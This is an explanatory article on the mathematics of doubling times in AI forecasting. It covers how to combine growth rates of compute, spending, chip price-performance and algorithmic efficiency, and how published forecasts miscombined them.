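# Doubling times in AI forecasting: why they are hard to combine and how they mislead

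## What a doubling time measures and how AI forecasters came to use it

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Demographers use doubling times for populations, and bankers use them for compound interest. They have also become a standard way to report growth in artificial intelligence, such as growth in the computation used to train a model, the computation a dollar buys, and the length of the tasks a model can finish. Forecasters combine such figures from research groups to make predictions about later years.

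Doubling times can't be combined by adding or averaging them. For example, the computation behind the largest AI models can be treated as the dollars spent times the computation each dollar buys. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which means they double every 6.6 months, and the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years. Together, these figures imply that computation doubles about every five months, which is faster than either input and close to the dashboard's separate estimate of 5.2 months for training computation. Adding the two doubling times would give more than two years, and averaging them would give about 14 months. Both methods fail because a doubling time is the inverse of a growth rate measured in doublings per year, and those rates add when two quantities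 are multiplied.

### Growth rates, logarithms and the formula

A quantity grows exponentially when every stretch of time of a given length multiplies it by the same number. Money at a fixed rate of interest does this. If the quantity starts at x₀, its size after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · e^(g·t)

where e is the constant 2.718… and g is the growth rate.

To get g out of the exponent takes a logarithm. The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must rise to produce it, so the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is also 3. The natural logarithm, written ln, has e as its base. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and taking them on both sides gives

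ln x(t) = ln x₀ + g·t

which is a straight line with slope g. This is also roughly how researchers arrive at the published figures. They plot the logarithm of, say, training computation against the dates of the models, fit a straight line and read off the slope.

The doubling time T is the value of t at which the quantity reaches 2x₀:

x₀ · e^(g·T) = 2x₀, so e^(g·T) = 2, so g·T = ln 2, so **T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g**

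Because x₀ cancels, the doubling time is the same wherever on the curve one starts. Each doubling adds as much as the quantity had gained in its whole history. A quantity that grows by a fixed amount each year has no constant doubling time. For example, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The dashboard gives no doubling time for the index, and one would not mean much because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

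### The same growth in five units

A doubling time of T years is equivalent to 1/T doublings per year. It is also equivalent to 0.301/T orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, because an OOM is a factor of ten and one doubling is 0.301 of an OOM. The yearly multiple is 2^(1/T), and the yearly percentage growth is 100 × (2^(1/T) − 1).

The table applies these formulas to four trends from Epoch AI's dashboard, three older estimates whose history is described below, and two round numbers for reference.

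| Quantity | Doubling time | Doublings per year | OOMs per year | Yearly multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2018 (2018 estimate) | 3.4 months | 3.53 | 1.06 | 11.5× | 1,055% |
| *One OOM a year* | 3.6 months | 3.32 | 1.00 | 10× | 900% |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 2.32 | 0.70 | 5× | 400% |
| Training costs | 6.6 months | 1.81 | 0.54 | 3.5× | 250% |
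| Length of task AI can complete, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.71 | 0.52 | 3.3× | 228% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9.1 months | 1.32 | 0.40 | 2.5× | 150% |
| *One doubling a year* | 12 months | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2× | 100% |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 20.9 months | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.49× | 49% |
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 24 months | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.41× | 41% |

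The dashboard gives three of its trends as a yearly multiple, a doubling time and a number of orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, and the three figures for each trend agree apart from rounding. Training compute grows 5-fold a year. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by ln 5 (1.609) gives a doubling time of 0.431 years, or 5.2 months, and the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, which the dashboard rounds to 0.7. Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, which works out to 9.08 months and 0.398 OOM, and the dashboard lists 9 months and 0.40. Rounding makes a small difference for chip performance per dollar. The listed doubling time of 1.7 years implies a yearly multiple of 1.50, and the listed 0.17 OOM implies 1.48, while the dashboard gives 1.49.

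Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, along the trend for the top five models. That is four orders of magnitude, which would take 5.7 years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so the rate is also roughly consistent with growth over this longer period.

The "rule of 70" estimates a doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, but it is inaccurate at the high growth rates found in AI. It works for an economy growing 3% a year because ln(1 + r) is close to r when r is small. At 49% annual growth, the rule gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, when the true figure is 1.7 years. At 400%, it gives 2.1 months instead of 5.2.

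### The quantities behind the figures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total alone does not show how fast the chips ran.

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI tracks how much the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. An exponential fitted to this series averages the flat period and the jump into steady growth of 49% a year.

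Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If today's methods need a quarter of the compute that the base year's did, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

Unlike the other measures, the time horizon tracks what models can do rather than what goes into them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success at a task from the time people need for it. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI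 Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

### From Moore's law to task lengths

The computing industry used doubling times long before AI forecasters did. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to every two years. The two-year version of Moore's law became the standard for judging other rates of progress in the industry, and people still use it that way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts the doubling times of AI metrics from technical performance to investment and compares them with Moore's law.

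OpenAI brought doubling times into AI forecasting in May 2018, when its *AI and compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. That is a little over 18 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each, about the gap between the two systems. OpenAI noted that a two-year doubling time would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period. It attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

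AI Impacts, a group that studies questions about the future of AI, preserves an earlier version of the passage that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and put Moore's law at 18 months. The change to the first figure slightly raises the yearly multiple, from 10.8 to 11.5 (OpenAI rounded to "roughly a factor of 10"). The change to the Moore's law figure affects the comparison more, because doubling every 18 months would have given a 12-fold increase instead of a sevenfold one.

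OpenAI's estimate rested on 15 systems, as noted by Sevilla and colleagues (2022), who later built a much larger dataset. OpenAI aimed to get each system's compute right to within a factor of two or three, which is only about half an OOM in a series that spans five and a half. The choice of systems is a bigger worry, because a few famous projects could easily set the slope of a trend based on so few points. OpenAI picked results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate it. A later addendum added rougher data going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, in step with Moore's law.

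Forecasters quickly began using this doubling time. Less than eight weeks after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) started from it in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and asked what would follow if experiments kept growing at that rate.

The largest training runs did not keep growing so fast. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, which compared newer training runs with OpenAI's chart, found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. A 3.4-month doubling time implies more than ten doublings in three years. Growth over a longer period falls between these two rates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports growth of about 4× a year from 2010 to 2022 and recommends 4–5× a year as a summary of the recent trend, which is a doubling every five to six months. The 3.4-month figure is now of historical interest, but forecasters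 still use doubling times.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied the doubling time to abilities rather than inputs. It introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of a task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. It found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had time horizons of around 110 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later data, converts the seven months to about 3.3× a year, which matches the table. O'Neill and colleagues convert it to growth of "over 200%" a year and conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the time horizon measures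 task length and nobody has shown that a task twice as long needs twice the capability.

Even "seven months" is approximate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more and longer tasks, puts the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days and describes this as seven months. It is closer to six and a half calendar months, which means growth of 3.6× a year rather than 3.3×. For models released since 2023, the same revision gives 131 days, or almost 7× a year. By late 2026, measurement itself had become difficult. METR marks its readings above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

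### Why the unit caught on, and a complaint from inside the field

Doubling times are appealing partly because people can use them to estimate a date without logarithms. A month of human work, say 160 hours, is 87 times as long as the 110-minute time horizon of early 2025. Reaching it would take about six and a half doublings, or just under four years at seven months each. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate in the same way when they say that, if their results carry over to real software work, AI will within five years automate many tasks that now take people a month. Saying that the natural logarithm of the time horizon rises by 1.19 a year gives the same information, but would probably have persuaded fewer people.

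METR's choice to measure task length also helped doubling times catch on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart badly misleads people about how AI performs in real workplaces, but he also calls it one of the clearest ways there has been to convey that AI was growing exponentially. Some of that clarity surely comes from the task lengths, which are easy to picture, rather than from the doubling time.

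Epoch AI's dashboard lets readers switch between units, but its headlines still use doubling times. In October 2026, it announced in *Data Insights* that new global AI computing capacity "is doubling every 9 months", and gave the equivalent growth rate, 2.5× a year, in the line below.

Yet Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla, who also led the 2022 study of training compute, objected sharply to the unit in September 2023, eighteen months before METR's paper. In *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described a months-long debate among his colleagues over how to report growth. He wrote that doubling times had become the standard in AI forecasting but were "a terrible metric", though he granted that they are intuitive and familiar to researchers and policymakers. He argued that they are very hard to calculate with and very sensitive to noise. Combining a trend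 in spending with a trend in price-performance, as in the example at the start, means adding reciprocals and then inverting the sum, which few people can do in their heads. As for noise, Epoch AI had once produced a set of doubling times that ranged from days to years. The staff argued over them because some looked like mistakes, but Sevilla said the problem was the staff's intuitions about doubling times.

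## Combining factors that multiply

Sevilla's complaint about calculation arises because many of the quantities that AI forecasters track are products of other quantities. Training compute, for example, is spending multiplied by price-performance. If every factor grows exponentially, so does the product, and its doubling time depends only on the factors' doubling times.

### The reciprocal rule

Suppose spending doubles every T₁ years and price-performance every T₂ years. In t years spending doubles t/T₁ times, which makes it 2^(t/T₁) times as large as at the start. Price-performance becomes 2^(t/T₂) times as large. Multiplying the two gives the growth of training compute:

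2^(t/T₁) × 2^(t/T₂) = 2^(t/T₁ + t/T₂) = 2^(t·(1/T₁ + 1/T₂))

The exponents add because both powers have the same base. A quantity with doubling time T grows as 2^(t/T), so T must satisfy

**1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂**

or, solved for T, T = T₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂). Electrical engineers use the same formula for resistors in parallel. Since 1/T is the number of doublings per year, the rule amounts to adding up doublings, and each further factor adds another term. A factor that shrinks contributes a negative term, with its halving time in the denominator. The price of computation is a common source of confusion here. A halving time for the price is the same thing as a doubling time for computation per dollar, so it counts as growth.

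Growth rates in OOMs per year also add, and yearly multiples multiply. Percentages approximately add, but only when they are small. Growth of 2% and 1% combines to 3.02%. If training costs grow 250% a year and chip performance per dollar grows 49%, the combined growth is about 420%, not 299%, because the yearly multiples are 3.5 and 1.49 and their product is 5.2.

The rule holds for past growth regardless of how the factors are related. It holds for a forecast only if each factor keeps growing at the same rate when another factor's growth rate changes, which often doesn't happen in practice.

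### How short the combined doubling time can be

When both factors grow, 1/T is larger than either 1/T₁ or 1/T₂, so T is shorter than both doubling times. There is also a limit on how much shorter. Take n growing factors and call the shortest of their doubling times T_min. None of the n terms exceeds 1/T_min, so their sum is at most n/T_min, and therefore

T_min/n ≤ T < T_min

When n growing factors are multiplied, the product's doubling time is shorter than T_min, the shortest doubling time among the factors, but no shorter than T_min/n. It equals T_min/n only if all the factors grow at the same rate. These limits give a quick check on any combined figure. For example, training costs double every 6.6 months and chip performance per dollar doubles more slowly, so their product must have a doubling time between 3.3 and 6.6 months. Adding or averaging the two doubling times gives more than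 6.6 months, so both methods are wrong.

### Ratios

Dividing one growing quantity by another subtracts its rate:

1/T = 1/T₁ − 1/T₂

If the two doubling times are equal, the ratio stays constant and has no doubling time. If the denominator grows faster, T is negative, and its absolute value is the ratio's halving time.

A ratio can take far longer to double than either of its parts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. These rates give similar doubling times of 6 months and 7.6 months, but Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's grows by a factor of only 4/3 a year, so it takes 29 months to double. Small changes in the inputs also change this result a lot. If OpenAI's doubling time were 7 months instead of 7.6, the ratio would take 42 months to double. The two versions of Moore's law in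 circulation, with doubling times of 18 months and 24 months, differ only by a factor that doubles every six years, since 1/18 − 1/24 = 1/72.

### Sevilla's two examples

To show how awkward doubling times are, Sevilla supposed that spending on training runs doubles every 0.6 years and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. The reciprocals, 1.667 and 0.4 doublings a year, add up to 2.067. Inverting that gives a doubling time of 0.48 years for training compute, or 5.8 months.

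In OOMs per year, the same rates are 0.301/0.6 = 0.50 for spending and 0.301/2.5 = 0.12 for FLOP per dollar. They add up to 0.62 OOMs per year, or 4.2-fold annual growth. Converting from doubling times still takes two divisions, so using OOMs saves work only if researchers publish their rates in OOMs.

The OOM version also shows where the growth comes from. Spending supplies 0.50 of the 0.62, or about four fifths, so the answer hardly depends on the hardware trend. Replacing Sevilla's 2.5 years with Epoch AI's current 1.7 shortens the combined doubling time only from 5.8 months to 5.3. Cutting the spending figure by the same proportion, from 0.6 years to 0.41, would shorten it to 4.2 months.

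Sevilla's other example is a kind of calculation he said he does in his head all the time. Training runs stood at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and he asked how long effective compute would take to reach 10³⁰, five OOMs higher. He supposed that hardware grows at 0.4 OOM a year, investment at 0.1 and algorithms at 0.5. These rates add up to 1.0 OOM a year, so effective compute would reach 10³⁰ in five years.

He added that if investment stopped growing, the pace would halve and the crossing would take ten years. This is wrong if the rates are in the order he gave them, because investment growth then contributes 0.1, and without it the total falls only to 0.9.

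| Growth that stops | Remaining growth (OOMs per year) | Years to cross 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| The 0.1 (investment, as listed) | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| The 0.4 (hardware, as listed) | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| The 0.5 (algorithms, as listed) | 0.5 | 10.0 |

He most likely listed the numbers in the wrong order. In his spending example, investment grows at 0.50 OOM a year and hardware at 0.12. A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 used 0.4 OOM a year for the historical rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision. If the 0.1 is for hardware, the 0.5 for investment and the 0.4 for algorithms, his conclusion is correct.

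The mistake is easy to catch in OOMs, because 0.1 is clearly not half of 1.0. As doubling times, the three rates are 9.0, 36.1 and 7.2 months, and the total is 3.6 months. Few readers would notice from these figures that removing the factor that doubles every 36.1 months cannot double the total's doubling time.

### When one quantity is a power of another

Sometimes a quantity depends on an input but does not grow in proportion to it. If Y varies as X^a, then

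ln Y = constant + a · ln X

and the growth rate of Y is a times the growth rate of X. The doubling time of Y is therefore T/a, where T is the doubling time of X. The exponent a is the elasticity: a 1% rise in X goes with a rise of about a% in Y.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an international pause on frontier AI development. In the model, a laboratory's research capacity is its research compute raised to the power 1/2 (an elasticity of one half), so quadrupling the compute only doubles the capacity. Installed compute doubles every six months. If a fixed share of it goes to research, research capacity doubles every twelve months.

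This matters for how long a pause can hold, because in the model compute keeps growing while both countries comply. After 24 months compute has doubled four times, to 16 times its initial level, but research capacity has doubled only twice. A country that broke the agreement then could do research at four times the initial pace for the same level of AI. The weaker country in Gan's example would need 5.7 months to catch up with the stronger one, down from 12 at the start. With an elasticity of 1, the pace would have risen 16-fold and the catch-up time would have shrunk much further. Gan assumed the six-month doubling time and the elasticity of one half for illustration and did not estimate them.

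If Y varies as X₁^a · X₂^b, each input's growth rate is weighted by its exponent, so 1/T = a/T₁ + b/T₂. The bounds above no longer apply, because Y can double more slowly than any of its inputs when the exponents are small.

When growth is expressed as a yearly multiple, an elasticity acts as an exponent. Halving the growth rate means taking the square root of the multiple, and doubling the rate means squaring it, though it is easy to double the multiple by mistake. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) puts hardware improvement at 1.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency at 3×, and describes the algorithmic rate as about twice that of Moore's law. Twice the growth rate of 1.5× a year is 1.5², or 2.25× a year. Growth of 3× a year is 2.7 times as fast as growth of 1.5×.

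### What drives the growth of training compute

Training compute can be divided into spending and price-performance, or into physical factors. In physical terms, it is the number of chips, times the peak number of operations each can perform per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the share of that peak the chips actually reach (their utilization). Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip performance, chip numbers and training time for the largest models of their day since 2018. The table gives its median yearly multiples, with conversions.

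| Quantity | Yearly multiple (10th to 90th percentile) | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance (FLOP per second) | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 0.50 | 24.2 months |
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 0.76 | 15.9 months |
| Training time | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 0.61 | 19.6 months |
| *The three medians multiplied* | 3.65 | 1.87 | 6.4 months |
| Product for models with all three known | 4.27 (3.58–4.93) | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
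| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 (3.74–4.62) | 2.06 | 5.8 months |

The factors multiply to 3.65× a year, but training compute grew 4.17× a year. The missing growth is 4.17/3.65, or 1.14× a year, equivalent to one more factor that doubled about every five years.

The most likely cause of the gap is utilization, which belongs in the product but which Epoch AI left out. Utilization rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures. Including it would raise the product to 4.0× and account for nearly all of the gap.

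Epoch AI instead attributes the gap to each trend coming from a different set of models, because developers publish some details of a model and withhold others. The table supports this explanation. When Epoch AI took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a single trend to the results, it got 4.27×. That is slightly more than the direct estimate even without utilization, and the difference is not statistically significant. So the different sets of models explain most of the gap, and adding utilization would push the 4.27× further above the direct estimate.

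The decomposition also shows how much each factor contributed. Epoch AI divides the logarithm of each factor's yearly multiple by the sum of the logarithms, which is the same as dividing each factor's doublings per year by the total. Chip numbers account for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip performance for the remaining quarter or so. These shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale, because the factors' yearly increases of 69%, 53% and 41% don't add up to the total growth of 317%.

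Training time cannot keep growing like this. A developer that trains for a very long time ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, and would have done better to start later. In a separate analysis of frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4× a year. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

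Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Without the 1.4× from longer runs, yearly growth would be 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6×, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. But developers could respond by using more chips, in which case growth might not slow at all.

### Inference capacity and the growth left over

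Analysts can also use the rule in reverse, dividing the growth factor of a product by that of one component to find the combined growth of the others. For example, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, because 2/1.65 ≈ 1.21.

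Epoch AI's figures for inference, the running of trained models, leave a bigger remainder. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while its computing power, counted in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a remainder of 1.8×. The doubling times are 5.4 months for agent capacity, 8.7 months for computing power and 14.6 months for the remainder.

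The remainder has a physical meaning. Li's index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Under this load, a chip's raw speed often matters less than its memory capacity and how quickly it can move data. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study, the index also reflects the links between chips and the chips' support for low-precision arithmetic. The same account gives a 90% range of 4.2× to 5.1× for the growth in agent capacity from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. If the 2.6× were exact, the remainder would be between 1.6× and 2.0×.

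It would be a mistake to treat the 1.8× as a steady trend, because most of it seems to come from a one-off switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026, these chips made up 50% of the world's AI computing power and 73% of its agent capacity, so a unit of Blackwell computing power provides 2.7 times as much agent capacity as a unit from other chips. A stock of chips that went from no Blackwell to half Blackwell would gain about 1.85× in agent capacity from the change in mix alone. The real stock already had some Blackwell chips in mid-2025, so the change in mix cannot explain quite all of the 1.8×.

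Epoch AI expects growth to slow. By its index, capacity per chip rose 8-fold from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, but will rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the VR200. The index measures potential performance, which a chip may not reach in use. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index predicted.

### Forecasts that multiply yearly multiples

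Several recent forecasts avoid reciprocals by working in yearly multiples. Genewein and colleagues multiplied 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25× growth in effective compute a year, then rounded it down to 10× to be conservative. The rounding lengthens the doubling time only from 3.4 months to 3.6. But they then extended the trend for ten years and got 10 billion-fold growth. Without the rounding, they would have got 32 billion-fold.

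MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, used the same method to estimate how fast the number of running AIs could grow. They put efficiency growth at 10× a year, meaning that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls to a tenth each year, and growth in the computing power available for inference at 2.5× a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 25× a year, a doubling every 2.6 months, if developers use all these gains to run more copies of equally capable models.

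The 2.5× is close to other estimates of growth in the world's AI chips, so the result depends mostly on the 10×. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's two arguments for the 10× is that prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. That is a 500-fold drop, or 10× a year if it took 2.7 years. But cheaper hardware also lowers prices, and it is part of the 2.5× too, so the two factors may overlap.

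Their other supporting argument is theoretical and depends on an elasticity, which measures how much running costs fall as training compute rises. Effective training compute grows about 10× a year, and they write that doubling it very roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability, which would be an elasticity of 1. But their footnote implies two different elasticities. In experiments with a board game, 10 times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute during play, an elasticity of almost 1.2. For language models, they reason that dividing a model's size by X makes it X times cheaper to run and X² times cheaper to train, because developers shrink the training data in proportion. Running efficiency is then the square root of training efficiency, an elasticity of one half.

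The choice makes a big difference to the answer:

| Elasticity | Running efficiency per year | Number of AIs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (language-model argument) | 3.2× | 7.9× | 4.0 months |
| 1 (used in the text) | 10× | 25× | 2.6 months |
| 1.18 (board game) | 15× | 37.5× | 2.3 months |

The language-model argument is the more relevant of the two, so the theory supports 25× less strongly than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. The price record is better evidence for 25×.

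They also compare the 25× with human research effort, which grows by at most 4% a year, and conclude that AI effort is growing at least 600 times faster. The 600 comes from dividing 2,400% by 4%. Dividing large percentages, like adding them, gives a result that depends on the length of the period. With monthly growth rates, 31% and 0.33%, the ratio is 94. Counting doublings gives the same ratio for any period. AI effort doubles 4.64 times a year and human effort 0.057 times, so AI effort is growing 82 times faster, which is still an enormous difference.

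### An early forecast built from doubling times

The best-known forecast of this type predates these. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published a report estimating when AI could become transformative, meaning roughly as consequential as the industrial revolution. She made several guesses at how much compute it would take to train such a system, based on "biological anchors" such as the computation in a human brain. She then used separate trends for hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when developers could afford the training.

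Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures for the years from 2025 with those implied by a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament figures come from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute, halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run, doubling time | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
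| Compute needed for a fixed result, halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| *Effective compute, combined doubling time* | 9–11 months | 12 months |

Both halving times count as growth because cheaper compute and lower compute requirements each raise effective compute. Hadshar notes that Cotra used a spending doubling time of 2 years for 2025 to 2040, which would shorten the combined doubling time to between 8.6 and 10.1 months.

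Although the combined doubling times are close, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 with the superforecasters' inputs, compared with her own 2020 median of 2050. This is partly because the superforecasters expected a much lower starting point. They predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra expected $1 billion for 2025, and they expected a dollar to buy less than a fifth as much compute. Together, these differences amount to a factor of about 155 in starting compute, or about seven doublings.

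The combined figure also hides a disagreement about what would drive progress. Without algorithmic improvements, effective compute would double every 15 months on Cotra's figures and every 33 months on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' fast rate for algorithms offsets this slower growth in the combined figure, but that rate came from a question about image classification that covered only the years to 2030. Hadshar attributes most of the difference in dates to hardware prices and spending.

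Cotra's biggest error was about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it against Epoch AI's data. The forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, and the data showed 10.7×. (The 3.6× is faster than Cotra's figures from 2025 onwards imply, probably because she expected spending to climb steeply until 2025.) For algorithms alone, the forecast rate was 1.3× a year and the rate in the data was 3.0×.

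The annual growth factor for effective compute was about 3.0 times the expected one. Algorithms account for a factor of 3.0/1.3, or 2.3, which is roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 1.3 a year is close to what longer training runs contributed, which the forecasts had ignored.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She used a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark. The 1.3× a year in Crox's comparison is equivalent to a halving time of 2.6 years, and the observed 3.0× a year to one of 7.6 months. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model,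 its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

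## When factors overlap, depend on each other or add up

The reciprocal rule gives a correct forecast only if the quantities multiply, the forecaster counts each one once, and any of them can slow down without affecting the others. Many AI forecasts fail at least one of these conditions, and the resulting doubling times can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Counting the same growth twice

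Epoch AI's dashboard lists training compute (5× a year), training costs (3.5×) and chip performance per dollar (1.49×). Training compute is already the product of the other two, so multiplying all three as if they were separate drivers of progress counts the same growth twice. This squares the yearly multiple and halves the doubling time, giving 26× a year, or a doubling every 2.6 months. Over three years, the mistake turns 125-fold growth into almost 18,000-fold.

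Checking the units catches this error. Dollars per training run times FLOP per dollar gives FLOP per run. Multiplying by training compute again gives FLOP squared, which doesn't measure anything.

The check doesn't work for growth factors that have no units. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew faster, at about 4× a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Chip efficiency therefore contributed about 1.33× a year. A forecaster who multiplied the 4× by 1.33 "for better chips" would count chip efficiency twice and get 5.3×.

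Algorithmic efficiency has no units either, and it can overlap with compute through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. As Anson Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI, researchers usually count only the small model's compute. The large model's compute then shows up as an efficiency gain, in this case of more than 30×. If the forecaster's compute trend also includes the large model's compute, the forecaster counts it twice.

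### How researchers estimate effective compute

The idea of effective compute assumes that better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, better methods move the line to the left, because a model reaches the same level with less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. A single number can describe the gain only if the new line is parallel to the old one. If the slopes differ, the gain depends on the level of capability at which it is measured.

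To estimate the shift, researchers need each model's release date, training compute and score on a measure of capability. They can then choose a level of capability and fit a line to the decline over time in the compute needed to reach it, or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and date across the whole dataset.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists earlier doubling-time estimates of 16 months from 2020, 9 months from 2022 and 8 months from 2024. The first two came from computer vision. The third, by Ho and colleagues, used hundreds of language models and is equivalent to 2.8× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, has a main estimate of 6× a year, or a doubling every 4.6 months. Reading the gains directly from individual models gave a median of about 10×, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable.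 The error ranges on all these estimates are very wide.

If algorithms and compute were independent, a forecaster could multiply either estimate by the 5× growth in training compute. Effective compute would then grow 14× a year using the 2024 estimate and 30× using the 2025 estimate. The doubling times, 3.1 and 2.4 months, differ by less than a month, but after three years the forecasts differ almost tenfold.

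The 2024 study's estimate relies on the strong assumption of independence. In its model, efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false. If developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, the estimated effect of one can include the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this bias could make the growth estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

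### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and swapped out one modern component at a time, such as its optimizer or normalization method. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text). Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

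The combined savings were also smaller than the product of the separate ones. Multiplying them gives a total gain of 21.7× over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured gain with all the changes in place was 7.9×. That is 3.0 doublings instead of 4.4, presumably because some of the improvements fix the same weaknesses.

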